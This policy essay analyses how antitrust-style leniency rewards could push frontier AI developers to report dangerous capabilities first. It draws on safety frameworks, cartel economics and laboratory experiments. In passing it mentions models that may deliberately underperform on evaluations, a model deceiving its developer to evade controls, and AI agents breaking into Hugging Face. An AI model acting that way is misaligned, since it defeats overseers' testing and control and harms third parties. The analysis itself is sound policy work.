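# Rewarding the first AI developer to report a dangerous capability

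## Why reporting a dangerous capability can cost a developer its lead

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They test these models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks unaided. The developer is usually the first to learn of such a capability, often before it releases the model, and for a while nobody outside the company may know. Governments would like to hear early, partly because a rival's next model may have the same capability.

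A developer reports a dangerous capability by notifying a regulator or other designated body that its own model has, or may have, one. The report may lead to a restriction on training, internal use or release. If the restriction holds back only the developer that reported, its rivals gain ground. One possible remedy is to give the first developer to report a benefit that later ones do not get. Antitrust law does something similar for price-fixing cartels, where the first member to confess can escape punishment. Whether this could work for AI depends on how much a developer loses by reporting.

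### How a developer arrives at a finding

Most of the leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The frameworks set thresholds, which are written descriptions of the capability levels at which the company has to act.

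OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a qualitatively new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Until OpenAI has worked out what Critical-level safeguards would be, it must halt further development.

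To apply a threshold, the company tests the model and compares the results with the written description. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards the model needs, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The judgment on capability can be "reached", "not reached" or "cannot be ruled out". The third verdict is needed because a model may do worse in a test than in use, and OpenAI's framework includes the possibility that a model underperforms deliberately. A finding is the developer's judgment that its model has, or may have, a dangerous capability, so both "reached" and "cannot be ruled out" count.

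OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received both verdicts in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on a few days' preliminary results and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, started monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, and said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test it.

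By September 1 OpenAI had firmer evidence, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. All of these results come from OpenAI's account of its own tests.

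The two statements came twenty-five days apart, and OpenAI began restricting itself at the time of the uncertain one. A finding can therefore start to hold a developer back well before the developer knows whether the finding is right.

OpenAI also went public within a day, citing transparency. So developers sometimes disclose findings without a reward. How often they keep quiet is much harder to know, because outsiders can't count undisclosed findings.

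### What the developer stands to lose

The most visible loss is revenue, because a model in testing earns nothing and a model on limited release earns less than it could. OpenAI at first planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it gave a small group of vetted customers access to a second model that it rates Critical. Safeguards also cost money. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

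A developer's relative position is how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals, whatever it earns. A company that stops work for a month while its rivals continue falls back by a month. In August OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Not all of this was because of the finding about Astra. In July agents built on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and OpenAI was tightening its security in response to both the break-in and the finding. Governments can also set a single company back, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes that order.

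Reporting also exposes a developer to liability and bad publicity. If the model later does harm, a written admission that the developer knew what it might be capable of could help plaintiffs. Lawmakers also take notice. A news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, covered the Astra disclosure together with his call to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

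A company might put up with the lost revenue and still refuse to lose its place. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B when it finds a dangerous capability in its new model. A expects a report to bring a four-month restriction, and the model would have earned $1 billion a month. A's lead afterwards equals its old lead, minus the delay to A, plus the delay to B:

- If the restriction binds both companies, the lead is 3 − 4 + 4 = 3 months. A has lost $4 billion and nothing else.
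- If it binds only A, the lead is 3 − 4 + 0 = −1. A has lost $4 billion and is now a month behind.

Say that A values each month of relative position at $2 billion, because the leader attracts customers, investors and researchers and can use its best model to build the next one. The restriction on A alone then costs 4 + (4 × 2) = $12 billion. Say also that silence has an expected cost of $6 billion, from the chance that the capability does harm or comes to light anyway. A will report if it expects the restriction to bind both companies, because $4 billion is less than $6 billion. It will stay silent if it expects to be restricted alone. (In practice B would also pick up some of A's customers in the meantime, which makes the contrast sharper.)

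These figures are invented, but a lead of a few months is realistic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also distinguishes losing ground to competitors from losing revenue. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company, the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before listing its shares warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, as well as cost it revenue. The post also quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

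### Why incident laws mostly miss findings

A developer can find a dangerous capability in a model before anything has gone wrong and without anyone having failed in a legal duty. The July break-in, by contrast, was an incident. Its victim, Hugging Face, detected the attack and disclosed it five days before OpenAI explained where it had come from. The August judgment on Astra concerned only what a model might be able to do, so there was no victim to raise the alarm. Nor is it an offence in itself to train a model that turns out to be very capable.

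US state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in clearly qualified. A finding without harm or deception, like the one on Astra, seems to fall outside all four.

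Williams and Freund note that SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, so the states have some information. But a quarter is a long time between reports when leads last a few months.

Arnold and Llerena describe no benefit in these laws for the developer that reports first. They argue that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They also argue that if the duty to report applies only after a company has carried out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to test less thoroughly or not at all. Because a developer that has not tested for a dangerous capability has nothing to report, a reward for reporting would also have to encourage testing.

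*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists evidence of dangerous capabilities as a separate category of information to report, alongside harms and near misses. It also proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what others contribute. This gives a company a reason to take part but not to hurry, since the last to join gets the same access as the first.

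### How the developers themselves put it

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026 largely because of what its competitors might do. The new version, of February 24, dropped a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic reasoned that if it slowed down and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now presents many of the stronger safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, and will adopt them itself if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

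Anthropic's second reason bears more directly on reporting. Its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

It is debatable how much the February change altered in practice. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them, and Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms the risk has really changed and publicly announces the adjustment.

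In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argued that a pause by one company alone would change who the front-runner is but otherwise achieve much less. Verification is the hard part, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that secretly carried on could inherit the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that no other company had signed up. The Tech Trenches post called Anthropic's offer a pledge it would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse.

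Some suspicion is fair when companies cite competition as a reason not to slow down, because the argument is convenient and rules on their rivals would suit them. But in the autumn, the companies were more willing to slow down than their arguments would suggest. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that it did so without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date.

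Developers seem willing to give up some relative position voluntarily, at least when the loss lasts weeks and they decide when it ends. Reporting to a regulator could bring a longer restriction, and someone else would decide when to lift it. In a November 30 statement quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI asked for shared safety standards so that progress does not put more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

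Money could make up for the revenue a developer loses by reporting, and legal protection could reduce its exposure to liability. A lost lead is harder to compensate for, because it depends on what happens to the developer's rivals as well as to the developer itself.

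## How antitrust leniency makes cartel members race to confess

Members of a cartel secretly agree not to compete, for example by fixing prices, rigging bids or sharing out customers. In the United States this is a crime, for which companies pay heavy fines and executives can go to prison. It is hard to detect, because often only the people who made the agreement know about it. Under a leniency policy, prosecutors spare the first member to confess and cooperate. O'Brien notes in *Leniency Program FAQ Updates* (2017) that this always leaves someone to prosecute, because it takes at least two to make an agreement. O'Brien was then an official in the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, which runs the American programme.

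### Why the first version failed

The Division launched the programme in 1978. It drew about one application a year and exposed no international or large domestic cartels. In August 1993 the Division made three changes. Leniency became automatic for a qualifying company if the Division had not already heard about the cartel from someone else. A company could now qualify even if the Division had already heard about the cartel. Employees who came forward with their company and cooperated also escaped prosecution.

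The reform kept the basic offer of no prosecution for the first company to confess. It mainly made that offer more reliable and extended protection to the executives who had to decide whether to accept it. By 2003 the Division was receiving about one application a month, and by 2010 it reported a nearly twenty-fold increase on the original rate. Companies paid more than $5 billion in US antitrust fines between 1996 and 2010, over 90% of it from investigations assisted by leniency applicants. More than 80 jurisdictions now have a programme of their own. However, these are the Division's own figures, and they cover confessions and fines, so they don't show how many cartels the programme prevented.

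### How a company applies

The programme is open to companies and individuals that took part in the crime. It covers only price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* page. The current rules date from April 2022 and provide two routes to leniency.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy and Procedures* (2022), Type A leniency goes to a company that comes forward before the Division has started investigating or received information from any other source. The company has to report promptly and confess as a company, not just through individual executives. It also has to cooperate throughout the investigation, do its best to compensate the victims and improve its compliance programme. It can't have coerced others into the cartel or clearly have been the leader or originator. In return, the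 Division brings no criminal charges against the company or against current directors, officers and employees who cooperate.

Type B leniency is for a company that comes forward later, when the Division may already have information or an open investigation but lacks evidence likely to produce a lasting conviction. The company must be the first to qualify, and the Division must decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, given the company's role in the cartel and its criminal history. The Division also has discretion over whether to protect the company's employees. These terms give cartel members a reason to report early, as well as before one another.

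A company that has just found a suspicious email rarely has the whole story. The Division therefore hands out markers. A marker is a provisional place in the queue, which the applicant keeps for a limited time while it gathers evidence. To get one, the company has to do three things:

- report that it has found some information or evidence that it committed a criminal antitrust violation, and describe the general nature of the conduct;
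- name the industry, product or service closely enough for the Division to check that no one else has got there first;
- identify itself.

While one company holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy. Once the company has supplied enough information, the Division issues a conditional leniency letter. The company must then provide evidence of the violation and meet its other obligations. The final letter normally comes after the investigation and any prosecutions are over.

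The Division deliberately requires little evidence for a marker. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the guidance that came with the 2022 rules says companies should seek a marker at the first sign of possible wrongdoing, even if they are not certain that any occurred. The Division may ask for more detail when it already knows something about the cartel. A company has little reason to claim a marker frivolously, since doing so draws prosecutors' attention to its own conduct. The marker solves the problem of incomplete early evidence, which is also usual with findings about AI models.

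The 2022 rules also require a company to report the crime promptly after discovering it, and to prove that it did so. The Division generally treats the crime as discovered when the board, a company lawyer or a compliance officer first learns of the conduct. A company may make a quick preliminary investigation before reporting, but it is no longer eligible if it confirms its involvement and then waits until it learns of an official investigation. It is also ineligible if its authorised representative hears of possible illegal activity and refrains from looking further. By contrast, Arnold and Llerena feared that a developer could avoid the duty to report under the US state laws on AI incidents by not testing.

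Requiring companies to confess promptly can discourage those that have already waited too long, since they may have lost their chance of leniency and would then have less reason to confess.

### What the winner and the runner-up receive

The company that wins leniency escapes criminal prosecution and the fine. It also gets relief from civil lawsuits under the 2004 Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA). Customers who overpaid can normally sue for three times their loss, and they can hold any one member liable for the whole cartel's overcharges. The Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* explains that ACPERA removes the tripling and limits the successful applicant's damages to those from its own sales. If two companies each overcharged their customers by $50 million, either could ordinarily face claims of 3 × $100 million = $300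 million. The company with leniency would owe $50 million.

The second company to come forward gets much less. It can plead guilty and earn a smaller fine by helping the investigation. Under the 2022 guidance, the Division may sometimes settle for something short of a criminal conviction, especially if the company's own compliance programme uncovered the crime and the company reported it promptly. *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* (Krotoski and Sidhu, 2025) describes a case involving broiler chickens in which Tyson received leniency, while Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty and paid $107 million.

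The European Union offers leniency to more companies. The first applicant can receive full immunity, and later applicants can still get a substantial reduction in their fines if they add useful evidence, with smaller reductions for those who apply later. This gives the authority evidence from more companies, but a company loses less by coming second.

Companies in the United States also have to worry that their own employees will report the cartel first. Since 1994 an employee who took part in a cartel has been able to apply for leniency individually. In July 2025 the Division also began offering rewards. A whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions of at least $1 million can receive 15% to 30% of the fine. People who took part in the cartel can collect too, unless they coerced others or clearly led the scheme. Type A leniency is available only if the Division has heard nothing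 from any other source, so one employee's tip can make the whole company ineligible for it. Krotoski and Sidhu, two antitrust lawyers who used to work at the Division, conclude that companies must assume the race has become tighter.

### Why confession can pay

Take two companies, A and B, that have formed a cartel. Each earns an extra $80 million if it continues. If both stay silent, there is a 10% chance that the authority convicts them anyway, in which case each pays a fine of $200 million. The expected fine is therefore $20 million, and silence is worth 80 − 20 = $60 million to each. If only one confesses, the cartel ends, the one that confessed pays nothing and the other pays $200 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay $100 million. (The figures are ones that Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues used in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards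 in Antitrust* (2008), a laboratory experiment, converted from points into millions of dollars.)

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: +60, B: +60 | A: −200, B: 0 |
| A confesses | A: 0, B: −200 | A: −100, B: −100 |

If A is certain that B will stay silent, A should stay silent, because 60 is better than 0. If A is certain that B will confess, A should confess, because losing 100 is better than losing 200. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to stay silent.

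The same group of economists offer a way to calculate how much trust is enough. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, compare two quantities. One is the cost of betrayal, meaning how much worse off A is for having stayed silent when B confesses. Here that is 200 − 100 = 100. The other is the gain from loyalty, meaning how much better off A is for having stayed silent when B does the same, which is 60 − 0 = 60. Then

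minimum trust = cost of betrayal ÷ (cost of betrayal + gain from loyalty) = 100 ÷ 160 = 62.5%.

A should stay silent only if it is at least 62.5% sure that B will too. B makes the same calculation about A, and each knows the other is making it.

The larger the fine, the more A must trust the other company to stay silent. With a fine of $50 million, the cost of betrayal falls to $25 million and the gain from loyalty rises to $75 million, so A will stay silent if it sees at least a 25% chance that the other company will too, and the cartel is fairly safe. With a fine of $400 million, A needs that chance to be at least 83%. O'Brien calls leniency a "winner-take-all prisoner's dilemma", but in a true prisoner's dilemma each side does better by confessing whatever the other does. In this example, that is true only when the fine exceeds $800 million, the point at which a 10% chance of conviction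 wipes out the whole profit. Below that, A does better by confessing only if it thinks the other company is likely enough to confess.

A discount for the runner-up weakens this fear. Suppose A can wait for B to confess, apply second, and pay $120 million after a 40% discount. The cost of betrayal is then 120 − 60 = 60, and the minimum trust drops from 62.5% to 50%. An authority that rewards latecomers gets more evidence about the cartels it catches, but makes it easier for cartels to hold together.

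Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, showed that reduced fines make enforcement more effective but also lower the expected cost of joining a cartel, which could encourage companies to form them. In their model, the benefit outweighs this effect when the authority designs its policy optimally. Giancarlo Spagnolo, who also worked on both Bigoni studies, added in 2004 that a company can secretly undercut the agreed price while reporting the cartel. It gains sales and avoids the fine, while its partner loses sales and faces the fine. This makes it harder for companies to trust each other, even when they would profit from staying loyal.

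So far A and B agree on the odds of conviction. But each may have its own information, such as a hint that investigators have been talking to a customer. Harrington's *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* distinguishes two reasons to apply for leniency. A company may fear that the authority can convict it without anyone's help, which he calls the prosecution effect, or that another member will apply first, which he calls the pre-emption effect. The two fears reinforce each other. Even a company that thinks conviction is unlikely may confess, because it can't tell whether its partner has information suggesting otherwise.

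### Evidence from court cases and the laboratory

Nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find, so a rise in convictions could mean that the authority is catching more cartels or that there are more to catch. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem using all US indictments and information reports (which record other criminal cases) from a 20-year period around the 1993 reform. In the paper's model, better detection makes discoveries jump soon after a reform. If the reform also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries later decline because fewer cartels are left to find. Discoveries did jump and then fall, and the paper's estimates point to more detection and less cartel formation.

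This evidence is good but indirect, since other changes in enforcement at around the same time could produce a similar pattern. The finding also does not clearly extend to other programmes. Brenner's study of the EU's 1996 programme, which Bigoni and colleagues cite, found no significant increase in deterrence.

The figures for A and B come from an experiment in which Bigoni and colleagues could observe every cartel, because the cartels formed in a computer room. They recruited 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome and put them in anonymous pairs, with each person playing a company. In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. If both charged 3, the competitive price, each earned 100 points, and if both charged 9, each earned 180. But if one secretly charged 7 while the other stuck to 9, the one who charged 7 earned 296 and the other earned 20. Any pair that agreed to discuss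 prices counted as a cartel. Players could report their cartel secretly, before they learned the other player's price, or openly afterwards.

Each participant played under one of four regimes. The first had no enforcement. In the second, players faced a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 200, which they had to pay even if they reported. The third added leniency for a player who reported alone. In the fourth, that player also received the fine the other player paid.

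| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency plus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often pairs were in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| How often a player reported an existing cartel, per round | not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Leniency more than halved the incidence of cartels compared with fines alone. When players undercut the agreed price under leniency, 70% also secretly reported the cartel in the same round, whereas almost nobody did under fines alone. Cartels that ended in betrayal also tended not to re-form. Under fines alone, close to 40% of convicted pairs formed a new cartel immediately, which did not happen under leniency.

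But average prices under leniency were no lower than with no enforcement, because the cartels that survived were more stable and charged more. The 7.0 figure somewhat overstates this, because the price wars that followed a betrayal usually came after the cartel had legally ended. Without leniency, the threat of being reported helped some cartels keep prices up. In 29% of cases where only the other player had cheated, the victim reported openly and was fined, apparently to punish the cheat.

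Rewards lowered prices the most, but players also tried to form cartels more often than under plain leniency (48% versus 38% of the time). They seem to have done so mostly to betray their partner and collect the reward, and they reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round the cartels formed. A reward that goes beyond immunity can apparently lead people to create something to report.

In the follow-up experiment, with 256 students in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues tested whether players feared the authority or each other. In one version, the fine was 1,000 points and the authority had no chance of detecting a cartel, so only a report could lead to punishment. With leniency on offer, the rate of attempts to form a cartel was nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no enforcement, and about 26 percentage points lower than with the same fine and no leniency. If players cared only about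 the authority, the fine should have made no difference.

The instructions may have caused part of the fall, because only players in the versions with fines read that cartels were illegal. But the instructions can't explain the difference leniency made. The trust calculation gives a similar answer. With no chance of detection and a fine of 1,000, A would need to be 86% sure of B, and a student paired with a stranger is unlikely to be that confident.

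Under leniency, raising the chance of detection by an official investigation from zero to 2% made no significant difference. Cutting the fine from 1,000 to 200 points while raising the chance of detection from 2% to 10% left the expected fine at 20 points, but attempts to form cartels rose by 9 percentage points. So the players responded more to the size of the fine than to the chance of detection.

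The Division has a somewhat different view. O'Brien says a leniency programme needs fear of detection as well as severe sanctions and transparent rules. Both views may be right, because executives who have worked together for years probably trust each other more than students who have never met, and it may take an outside threat to make them nervous. In Harrington's model too, a company worries about its partner partly because the partner may have learned that investigators are close.

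### Why fewer companies come forward

According to JD Supra, both fines and the number of companies coming forward under the American programme had been falling for several years by 2022. It saw that year's changes as an attempt to revive the programme. The fall in applications is hard to measure because, as O'Brien acknowledged in 2017, the Division had stopped disclosing how many it received.

The most encouraging explanation for the decline in confessions is that leniency worked and fewer cartels remain. The other explanations are that companies have less reason to race. Lower fines reduce the penalty for losing, though fines may also have fallen because there were fewer cases. Some economists worry that handling many leniency applications leaves authorities too busy to run their own investigations, which would make companies less afraid of conviction. Confessing first also brings less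 of an advantage than it did, because the previous administration had begun to give companies credit for prompt reporting and good compliance programmes even if they were not first, and the Division kept this approach in 2022.

Executives may also have become less sure of their own protection. When the Division revised its guidance in 2017, defence lawyers complained that the changes would make it harder for individuals to escape prosecution and so discourage companies from applying. O'Brien replied that the policy had not changed. But predictability probably contributed a lot to the success of the 1993 reform, so even a mistaken belief that protection had become less certain could deter applicants. Without published numbers, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations matters most.

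### What the race depends on

In the example of A and B, the race breaks down if any one of four parts is missing. The most obvious is an existing penalty. If there were no fine, A would give up $80 million by confessing and get nothing in return. Because the cartel is already a crime, the government can offer a valuable reward by declining to punish the winner, without paying it anything.

The cartel members also share knowledge of the crime, so B can describe it as well as A can. If only A knew, nobody could report to the authority before A, and A would just compare the $60 million it expects from silence with the zero it gets from confessing. Harrington's companies all know about the cartel, though they differ in what they know about the investigation.

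For members to race, only the first to confess can receive leniency, or the first must at least receive much more than the second. If the authority spared everyone who confessed, each member could wait for another to confess and lose nothing by following. Bigoni and colleagues point out that large reductions in penalties for all members could bring in many applications and still do harm, because joining a cartel would become less risky.

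Finally, the winner's evidence has to be strong enough to convict the others. B's confession frightens A because it raises the chance of a $200 million fine from 10% to near certainty. If B confessed but had no useful evidence, A's expected fine would stay at $20 million and A could stay silent. The Division therefore requires the winner to cooperate throughout the investigation and normally withholds the final letter until any prosecutions of the other members are over.

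## What changes when the thing reported is not an offence

Unlike a cartel member, a developer that finds a dangerous capability has usually done nothing illegal, and it knows only about its own model. Much of what makes leniency work is therefore missing, and a government that wanted developers to compete to report first would have to find substitutes.

### Which parts of leniency carry over

When the reported finding is not an offence, a government has no prosecution to give up, and the closest equivalent is protection from liability. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, rules that protect a company from legal consequences when it discloses a risk. Without them, a company may have strong reasons to suppress the information. Some liability arises only from the report itself, though, so a developer can avoid it by staying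 silent. A safe harbour resembles leniency only if it also covers harm the developer would have to pay for even if it stayed silent.

The government could instead make it an offence not to report a dangerous capability. This needs a firm duty to report, and voluntary promises can be too vague to serve as one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on sharing information with governments and other developers, because its framework is full of phrases like "may" and "aim to". It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise worded like that.

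A regulator also cannot easily exempt the reporting developer from the restriction, because that developer's model is the one the regulator has most reason to restrict. The first developer to report still faces the restriction even if it receives a reward.

The second missing part is shared knowledge. Developer A can't tell the regulator what developer B's unreleased model can do, and A only partly knows what its own model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a behaviour nobody discovered until after the system's release.

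Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it too. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, note that companies have an incentive to test competitors' products for violations because they can get those products blocked from sale. They find that relying on competitors is effective in industries with a moderate number of companies that have strong brands and high quality, which fairly describes frontier AI. But this kind of testing requires a standard for the product to violate, and it comes too late for a capability that matters before release.

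A government can easily copy the rule that only the first to report gets the reward, but it is harder to make developers fear coming second. The runner-up in the earlier cartel example paid $200 million, whereas a developer that comes second may only miss a bonus.

Finally, A's report does not incriminate anyone. Tests on A's model cannot prove what B's model can do, but they are evidence about it, because the leading developers use similar methods and similar amounts of computing power. If a capability appears in one model, there is a good chance that other models of similar scale have it or soon will. A regulator could therefore extend the restriction to B, and B would then have a reason to fear A's report.

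### When reporting pays

Company A has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to report it. Company B is similar and may have found the same capability. How much B has to fear depends on how far the restriction extends. The calculation below uses invented numbers and does not come from a published model.

- **C** is what a restriction costs the developer it binds, leaving aside its relative position.
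- **G** is the value of the ground that one developer loses and the other gains when the restriction binds only one of them.
- **s** is coverage, the share of the reporter's competition that the restriction also binds, from 0 to 1.
- **q** is the chance that B reports first if A stays silent.
- **R** is the first-in reward.
- **dP** is the expected penalty for concealment: the chance *d* that the regulator discovers it, multiplied by the penalty *P*.

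C includes more than lost revenue. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal test results that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. Reports can also leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that if government AI safety institutes share test results with each other before a model's release, valuable information could reach competitors.

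If A reports, it collects the reward, bears the cost of the restriction and loses ground to whatever part of its competition the restriction does not bind:

value of reporting = R − C − (1 − s)G

If A stays silent, there is a chance q that B reports. A then gains ground on B to the extent that the restriction misses A, and bears the cost to the extent that it doesn't. A also risks the penalty:

value of silence = q[(1 − s)G − sC] − dP

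Reporting pays when the first value is greater than the second, which rearranges to:

R + dP > C + (1 − s)G + q[(1 − s)G − sC]

The left side is what the government has to supply, through some mix of reward and penalty. With C = 100 and G = 150, it has to supply more than the following:

| Coverage (s) | B unlikely to report (q = 0.2) | B likely to report (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 385 |
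| 0.3 | 220 | 272.5 |
| 0.6 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 85 |
| 1 | 80 | 10 |

With no coverage, A has more reason to stay silent if B is likely to report, because A can let B take the restriction and overtake B in the meantime. Full coverage reverses this effect. The restriction will probably reach A anyway, so A gives up little by reporting first and may as well collect the reward.

The effect of q reverses when A's gain in relative position from B's report equals A's cost from it, so (1 − s)G = sC. This happens when coverage, s, equals G/(C + G), which is 150/250 = 0.6 here. The prospect of a rival's report pushes A to hurry, as it does in a cartel, only when coverage is above that level. If relative position were worth more, say G = 400, coverage would have to exceed 0.8.

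The calculation simplifies a lot by assuming a single period, similar rivals and a certain reward for whoever reports. Over several periods, A could wait to see what B does, which is especially tempting when coverage is low. If B is well behind, it probably earns less from its models and so has less to lose from a restriction on everyone. If A hurries but has only an even chance of being first, the reward is worth half as much to A, so the government would have to double the reward.

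The size of G is also debatable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that there may be no advantage in being first. Companies that come later can copy the leader's research, learn from its experience of the market and face clearer regulation. If G were zero, the government would never have to supply more than C (100). Any amount of coverage would then give a developer a reason to hurry when a rival was likely to report.

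But people seem to care about falling behind even when nobody has shown that the leader wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They were more careful when the risk to themselves was high, but some unsafe development persisted because each player's choice depended on what the opponent did and who was ahead. Although the game was simplified, the result fits what the companies say about falling behind.

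Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, also list five things that help companies cooperate on safety, two of which correspond to parts of the calculation. Low exposure means that a company loses little if it cooperates and others don't. Here A's exposure is C + (1 − s)G. Low advantage means that a company gains little by letting others cooperate alone, and here that gain is (1 − s)G. Coverage reduces both, whereas a reward only compensates for the exposure.

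### How likely a rival is to report

B can report first only if its model has the capability, its tests reveal the capability and B decides to tell the regulator. So q is the product of three probabilities, and A's discovery of the capability in its own model raises the first.

Suppose A would normally put the chance that B's model has the capability at 30%, but raises this to 70% after finding the capability in its own model. Suppose also that B's tests would catch it 80% of the time, and that B reports whatever it finds. Then q = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and under full coverage A does better by reporting if R + dP exceeds 44. If the two companies' capabilities were unrelated, q would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and R + dP would have to exceed 76. Correlated discovery therefore makes a reward cheaper, provided that coverage is high. It is hard to say how strongly dangerous capabilities are correlated between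 developers. B's model might well have a capability that B has missed because its testing is worse than A's.

Whether B reports depends on what it expects A to do. Suppose coverage is full and R + dP is 50. If A expects B to report, A needs R + dP to be only 44, so it reports too. If A expects B to stay silent, q is zero and A needs 100, so it stays silent. B reasons in the same way, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling. The cartel members in the earlier example had the reverse problem, because they needed to trust each other to keep quiet. If developers are staying silent, a government could get them to report by raising R + dP above 100 at first, or by convincing each of them that the others will report.

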